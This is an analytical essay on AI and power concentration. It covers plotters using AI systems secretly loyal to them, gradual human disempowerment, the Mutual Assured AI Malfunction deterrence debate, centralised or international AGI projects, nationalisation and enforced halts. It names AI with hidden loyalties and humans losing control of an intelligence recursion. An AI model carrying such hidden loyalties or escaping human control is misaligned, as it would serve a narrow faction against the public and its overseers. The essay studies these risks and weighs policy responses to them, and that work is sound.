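Almost everyone would lose from a successful coup, including most of the plotter's allies. A ruler with loyal AI could later replace even the closest of them, so a sensible accomplice should refuse to help. This argument is strong if people know they are joining a coup. But Davidson and colleagues think the most plausible plotters would start out wanting far less power than they eventually took, and their allies would see only one modest step at a time. A plotter who relied on AI systems that were secretly loyal to them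 wouldn't need human allies.

### Losing control without a plotter

People might also lose power without anyone plotting to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests reasonably well only because they needed people to take part. As AI becomes a cheaper and better substitute for people in nearly every role, that need disappears. Companies that replace their workers outcompete those that don't, then use their profits to influence politics and public opinion, which makes it harder to protect the remaining workers.

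Davidson and colleagues compare the effect on governments to the "resource curse". States that live on oil money often pay less attention to their citizens because they don't need their taxes, and a state funded by taxes on AI companies might do the same. Norway is a partial counterexample. It found oil in 1969 and is still among the world's most democratic countries, but it was already a stable democracy and still needed its people to run the country.

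Kulveit and colleagues probably go too far in claiming that human participation is the only reason societies have served people's interests. Rich countries spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom no longer work. But pensioners vote, and many have children who pay taxes, so this example shows only that people can keep some power for a while after they stop being useful.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar describes something between this and a coup. Elections continue, and the candidate who offers voters the most generous benefits wins, but a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone else reads and believes. People go along with this because they are getting richer.

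Most remedies for coups would do little here. Law-following AI would have nothing to refuse if every step is legal, and an audit for secret loyalties would find nothing if there are none. Competition between suppliers might even reduce human involvement faster, because each supplier would have to cut it to keep up with the others.

The process would at least be easier to see coming than a coup. Governments already publish how much of their revenue comes from taxes on wages, for example, and a steep fall would show that they were depending less on their workers. But seeing it wouldn't be enough to stop it, because a country that reserved important jobs for people would grow more slowly and fall behind any rival that didn't.

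## Superintelligence between states, with mutual sabotage or a single project

Fear of falling behind a rival also pushes states towards superintelligence. A country that built it well before anyone else might be able to find its rivals' nuclear submarines, shoot down their missiles and shut off their power grids, and could then dictate terms to everyone. Other countries would have reason to worry even if they trusted its intentions, because it might lose control of the AI.

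Some proposals assume that several states will have advanced AI and rely on each to stop the others from getting too far ahead. Other proposals would put all the work into one project and then try to govern it. States could also agree that nobody builds superintelligence yet.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, a co-founder of Scale AI. They argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's project to build superintelligence rather than wait for it to succeed. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still strike back.

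Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a state would give up its bid for dominance because it expected rivals to sabotage its project before it succeeded, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack.

Hendrycks and his co-authors worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does all the research needed to build better AI. In their example, a developer runs 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year, and a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace. They also think people would probably lose control of a recursion at full speed. Rivals therefore have reason to fear a recursion whether or not the developer keeps control of it.

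A state that wanted to stop such a project could respond in increasingly drastic ways:

- Spy on the developer.
- Secretly disrupt the training of the model, or steal it.
- Openly attack the data centre or its power supply with hackers.
- Attack the same targets with weapons.
- Threaten things that have nothing to do with AI, at the risk of a wider war.

Hendrycks and his co-authors say that protecting a project from all this would be very hard. A government could bury its data centre, but construction would take three to five times as long, the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal insiders would still be a threat.

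### What the standoff depends on

MAIM works only if rivals can see and damage each other's projects and know what would provoke an attack. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defences, so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. Hendrycks and his co-authors want a similar understanding that states won't fortify their data centres. They also want states to build the largest centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and to explain in advance how they would respond to different kinds of project.

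Inspections would help a government tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs ordinary chatbots. AI might eventually do the inspecting, since it could read secret code and report only whether the site was breaking the rules. States would also have to keep large numbers of AI chips away from terrorists and reckless regimes, because threats might not deter them. The standoff is meant to give states time to set up proper verification, not to last for decades.

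Under MAIM, rival states restrain each other. This gives citizens little protection from their own government, because a ruler could use AI to seize power at home without alarming anyone abroad.

### Whether rivals could see enough

Jason Ross Arnold doubts that the United States and China could watch each other's AI work well enough for deterrence to hold. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he points out that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American officials said it had surprised them. Spies may also have many laboratories to watch at once. In addition, spying to monitor a rival looks much like spying to steal its technology.

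A government could miss a real bid for dominance or sabotage a harmless project. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival has a 5% chance of starting a recursion each year. Spies detect a real one 90% of the time, but they also raise a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. A government that acted on every alarm would attack a dangerous project in 4.5% of years and a harmless one in 9.5%, so about two thirds of its attacks would be mistakes. If inspections cut the false alarm rate to 1%, about one attack in six would be a mistake. In this example, better inspections would therefore improve stability more than better sabotage would.

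Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but reply that this is true of any race to superintelligence and that MAIM at least comes with proposals for inspection. This is a fair defence of the proposals, but it doesn't support the claim that MAIM already describes how the great powers will behave, because the inspections don't exist yet.

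### Where to draw the line

AI takes over research gradually, with no single event as unmistakable as a nuclear launch. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis argues that a developer could advance in steps so small that none of them would justify an attack. A red line set at full automation would be crossed very late and leave rivals little time to react. He also finds the plan circular, because states are supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage, but without inspections they can't tell when to carry out the threat.

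Hendrycks and Khoja answer that by most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which is long enough to disrupt it. They add that a line needn't be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. The comparison is limited because everyone would notice if the American power grid went down, but a company could hand over the last tenth of its research to AI without anyone outside knowing.

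Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the building of data centres large enough to train the best models. Outsiders can see both. But a line that early would delay many of the benefits of AI and turn MAIM into a way of enforcing a halt.

### Whether sabotage would deter anyone

Sabotage may only slow a project down. Developers save copies of a model as they train it and can go back to one saved before the damage. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Abecassis had watched war games in which the American and Chinese teams regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, but had yet to see the sabotage stop development.

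Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at the research organisation RAND raised a more basic problem, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that ignores the threat of sabotage loses, at worst, its project, which it would also lose by giving in. If the sabotage might fail, the state does better to carry on. The threat works only if carrying on would bring some further harm, such as attacks on other targets, and such attacks are the most likely to start a war.

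Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats can be useful even if the rival carries on. The rival would have to spend money on protection, it might choose less dangerous methods, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. These benefits are real but smaller than the original promise that threats would deter everyone from trying.

### The temptation to strike first

Sabotage can also provoke retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that the United States said in 2018 that it might answer a damaging enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear retaliation. They might also doubt that dominance was coming, since China has been only months behind and could steal an American model. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, think a recursion could turn a lead of months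 into an overwhelming one.

Arnold describes how fear could build on itself. Each side expects the other to attack once it thinks a breakthrough is close, so each has a reason to attack sooner. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the race could cause a war, and think that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might even prefer war if they lost hope of disrupting rivals in other ways. But they blame the race itself and believe MAIM would make it less volatile.

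Advocates of mutual sabotage are partly right, because governments would spy on and hack each other's projects even without a theory encouraging them. But they also want governments to accept sabotage more readily as self-defence, which would make it easier for a government that misread its rival to justify an attack. In the 1940s, Bertrand Russell and some American generals also believed that waiting would be fatal.

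Rehman's RAND colleagues Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr would rather make a rival's lead easier to survive. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends greater resilience to deter conflict without disrupting American progress. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and reassurance. A country that expects to survive falling behind has less reason to attack preemptively. But nobody knows whether anything could make a country resilient against superintelligence.

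### A single project under American control

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. The pressures that MAIM relies on would make such a programme dangerous. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a desert compound that China could easily see by satellite, with a research staff that would have to include many Chinese nationals. China would have little reason to wait for the result instead of sabotaging the project.

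Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether the government should centralise development but asks how to make such a project safer. She proposes seven features, and four of them bear directly on who could stop the project:

- A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, would have to approve new models and any wider permissions for existing ones.
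- Staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause, and at set checkpoints the project would have to show that it was safe to continue.
- Internal auditors and a separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe, independently of the people managing it.
- Staff who disagreed on safety could have someone else argue their case, so that they stayed anonymous.

The remaining features cover diplomacy, research on verification and limits on automated research. Staff would also test models at regular intervals, after every set increase in computing power and whenever a worrying ability appeared. In an emergency, a warning might go through a system like CRITIC, which the United States set up for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

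These features would help most if the project's leaders wanted to know about problems. The president would still command the soldiers guarding the site, and a board that tried to stop a president's most important weapons project would probably have even less support than OpenAI's board had in 2023.

### Sharing the project with allies

Belfield proposes that the United States build frontier models with its allies and private companies. They would start with a pilot project, increase their investment if it went well, absorb the remaining frontier projects and finally negotiate with adversaries. An international AI agency would monitor each country's rules, and only countries that complied could import the most advanced chips. Belfield thinks this plan could be safer and more legitimate than a project run by one state or by big technology companies. The plan would still leave one group of governments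 and companies, led by the United States, in charge of all frontier training.

People often suggest CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, as a model for a more equal project. Its member states own it, each has one vote on its council, and a member can leave after giving notice. Spain left in 1969 and returned in 1983. CERN also does no military work and publishes its results. This openness suits particle physics, but publishing a dangerous AI model would give everyone access to it.

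William MacAskill prefers Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites, as a model. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), he tentatively proposes an "Intelsat for AGI" with nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could join later. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project, and the project would hire one or more companies to train its models.

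| | US government project | Allied partnership | CERN model | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns it | The government controls it, though companies might stay private | The United States, its allies and companies | Member states | Countries and investors, with 52% for the United States |
| Who votes | An expert board on key decisions | The United States leads | Each member state has one vote | Countries, in proportion to their shares |
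| Who can leave | Staff can resign, but the government might compel companies to take part | Members, at the risk of losing access to chips | Members, after giving notice | The draft treaty has no exit clause |
| Who guards the guards | The board, auditors and whistleblowers | An AI agency that monitors national rules | The other member states | Founders with off-switches and parts of the model |

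### How much control the allies would have

Under MacAskill's plan, the United States would get 52% of the shares, the other founders would split 15%, and countries that cooperated without joining would split 10%. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%. The United States could make everyday decisions alone. A major decision, such as when to release a model or what values to train into it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

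Companies can buy shares but can't vote. If every share carried a vote, the founders together would have 67%, just enough for a major decision. If companies bought the whole 23%, only 77% of the shares would carry votes. The United States would hold 52/77 of those, or about 68%, and could reach two thirds without any other country. The only remaining check would be the requirement that five other founders agree, and MacAskill's draft treaty omits that requirement.

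The physical safeguards look stronger. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country could shut down the data centres. If it proved technically possible, each founder would also hold an encrypted part of the model, and two thirds of them would have to agree before anyone could unlock the model. A government that seized a data centre would have the machines but not the model. Acheson's consultants had no similar way to protect a plutonium plant. However, a model has to be unlocked while it is running, so this protection depends heavily on how well the founders could secure the model in everyday use.

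Intelsat's history is somewhat encouraging, as Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes in 1964, but important decisions also needed the support of some allies. To get a quick agreement that favoured it, the United States promised to renegotiate later. It kept the promise, and the permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped its share at 40%.

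The United States still needed its partners in 1973, because satellites were of little use abroad without foreign ground stations. A country with superintelligence might not need partners at all. MacAskill's draft would let the permanent agreement wait until five years after the project builds AGI or until 2045, whichever comes first. By then the allies could have lost most of their bargaining power, so they should settle the permanent terms before contributing chips and money. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that the first project to build AGI could become a world government without anyone planning it.

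### One Western project or several

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compared having a single Western project with having several. They were very uncertain, but their best guess was that centralising would do more harm than good.

A single project would end the race between Western companies. But regulation could also slow that race, and competition sometimes makes companies safer, since they examine each other's products and want to look responsible. A single project could either ease or intensify the race with China. Pooling the West's chips might give the United States a longer lead and more time to pause near the end of the race. But China might centralise too, or blockade Taiwan, which makes most of the best chips, and a government that had set up a project to beat China would find it hard to stop.

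A single project would also have fewer systems to protect and better help from the government. Suppose, for illustration, that five companies each have a 10% chance per year of losing a model to thieves. The chance that at least one loses a model in a given year is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. A single project would be safer as long as its own annual chance of theft stayed below 41%. Most criminals would probably fail to steal from it, but China's spies are far more capable, and they would try harder and start earlier if everything valuable were in one place.

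Hadshar and Davidson opposed a single Western project mainly because it would concentrate power. With no Western competitors, fewer outside experts could expose misconduct or find a secret loyalty, and the project would have less reason to sell its best models to others. It would also work closely with the president. Lawmakers could write in checks and balances, but the project might ignore them once it was powerful enough. Competition is harder to cancel than a rule, because a company has to keep up with its competitors whatever its leaders have promised.

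This doesn't contradict MacAskill's plan, because he mainly compares an international project with an American one. He is less sure that an international project would be better than well-regulated private companies.

### Whether to nationalise the companies

The United States could also create a single project, or something close to one, by taking over its existing AI companies. In June 2026 President Trump suggested that the government might take direct stakes in leading AI companies (Nolan, 2026, *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?*). Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to own half of the large ones. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, warned other technology executives that supporters of nationalisation had the momentum (Fortune, 2026).

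Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and calls the people who control it "thoroughly untrustworthy". He objects to a bill Anthropic has drafted, under which, by his account, regulators would block a model only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. He treats this as permission to cause any smaller harm, which is unfair because other laws would still apply. He is more convincing when he says that outsiders can't tell whether the companies' warnings are sincere or a way to attract investors. But public ownership wouldn't necessarily make the work more open, and the White House is still keeping secret its own framework for testing models.

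In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) say they believe public ownership could align the models with democratic values instead of profits. Investors have not rejected Anthropic, as its stock-market listing three months later showed.

In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer rejects both outright government ownership and milder versions such as equity stakes. He thinks competition reveals which ideas work, while officials would choose firms and products for political reasons. He also fears that government control would threaten free speech. He would rather address the risks with taxes and general regulations.

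Thierer's argument about innovation is good for most uses of AI but weak for superintelligence, where many people worry that progress is already too fast. The danger to speech is more serious, since a government that owned the leading models could shape what millions of people read. Ackerman gives strong reasons to distrust the current owners, but a case for nationalisation also needs reasons to trust future presidents. A partial stake might be worse than either full government ownership or none, because the government would profit when the companies grew, which would give it a reason to regulate them less strictly, and it still might not control them.

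### If nobody builds it yet

Halting the development of superintelligence would avoid the choice of who controls it. *Superintelligence Strategy* dismisses a voluntary halt, because armies want many of the capabilities it would stop and each side would suspect the other of cheating. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett describes a more enforceable agreement. States would ban training runs above a certain size, move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and track every new chip. They would also restrict research that made the limit easier to evade, and check each other's compliance. People could keep using existing models.

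Barnett argues that governments may lose this option before they decide whether they want it. A leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, nobody can prove every copy is gone. Chips are also spreading to more places, and better methods reduce the number needed for training. Estimates of that reduction range from a factor of 3 to 60 per year.

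If a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today and inspectors ignore groups of fewer than 16, someone could train it on a group that small after about eight years at the slow rate, or little more than two at the fast rate. A long halt would therefore have to restrict research as well as chips. Barnett suggests regular interviews with researchers, which would be intrusive, although he notes that few people can currently advance the frontier.

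Nobody knows where the points of no return are, and governments that wait for clearer evidence might get it too late to use it, so he wants them to act early. They could register chips, require chips to report their location, keep chip manufacturing in a few places and fund better monitoring, none of which commits anyone to a halt.

Even under a halt, the companies and states with the best existing models would keep their advantage, much as the five recognised nuclear powers did under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and somebody would have to control the inspectors. Barnett expects the United States and China to make the deal and bring in their allies, so other countries might have little say. He takes some hope from the START treaties, under which the Americans and Soviets accepted intrusive inspections despite deep distrust. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes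 a much smaller step, in which the United States would pause for a month when AI crossed agreed thresholds and invite other countries to negotiate treaties.

Barnett admits that enforcing a halt might require military force in extreme cases. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that threats of sabotage will lead to agreements that include inspections. Both plans therefore need verification and a credible threat, and they differ mainly in how early a state would have to stop.

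The United States already denies some computing power to China, its main rival. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese developers had been able to rent chips abroad that they couldn't import. The rule may protect the American lead by slowing them down, but it places no limit on American developers. A wider gap would also give China more reason to sabotage American projects. If China responds by building its own supply of advanced chips, a later halt will be harder to enforce, because inspectors will have more factories to watch.
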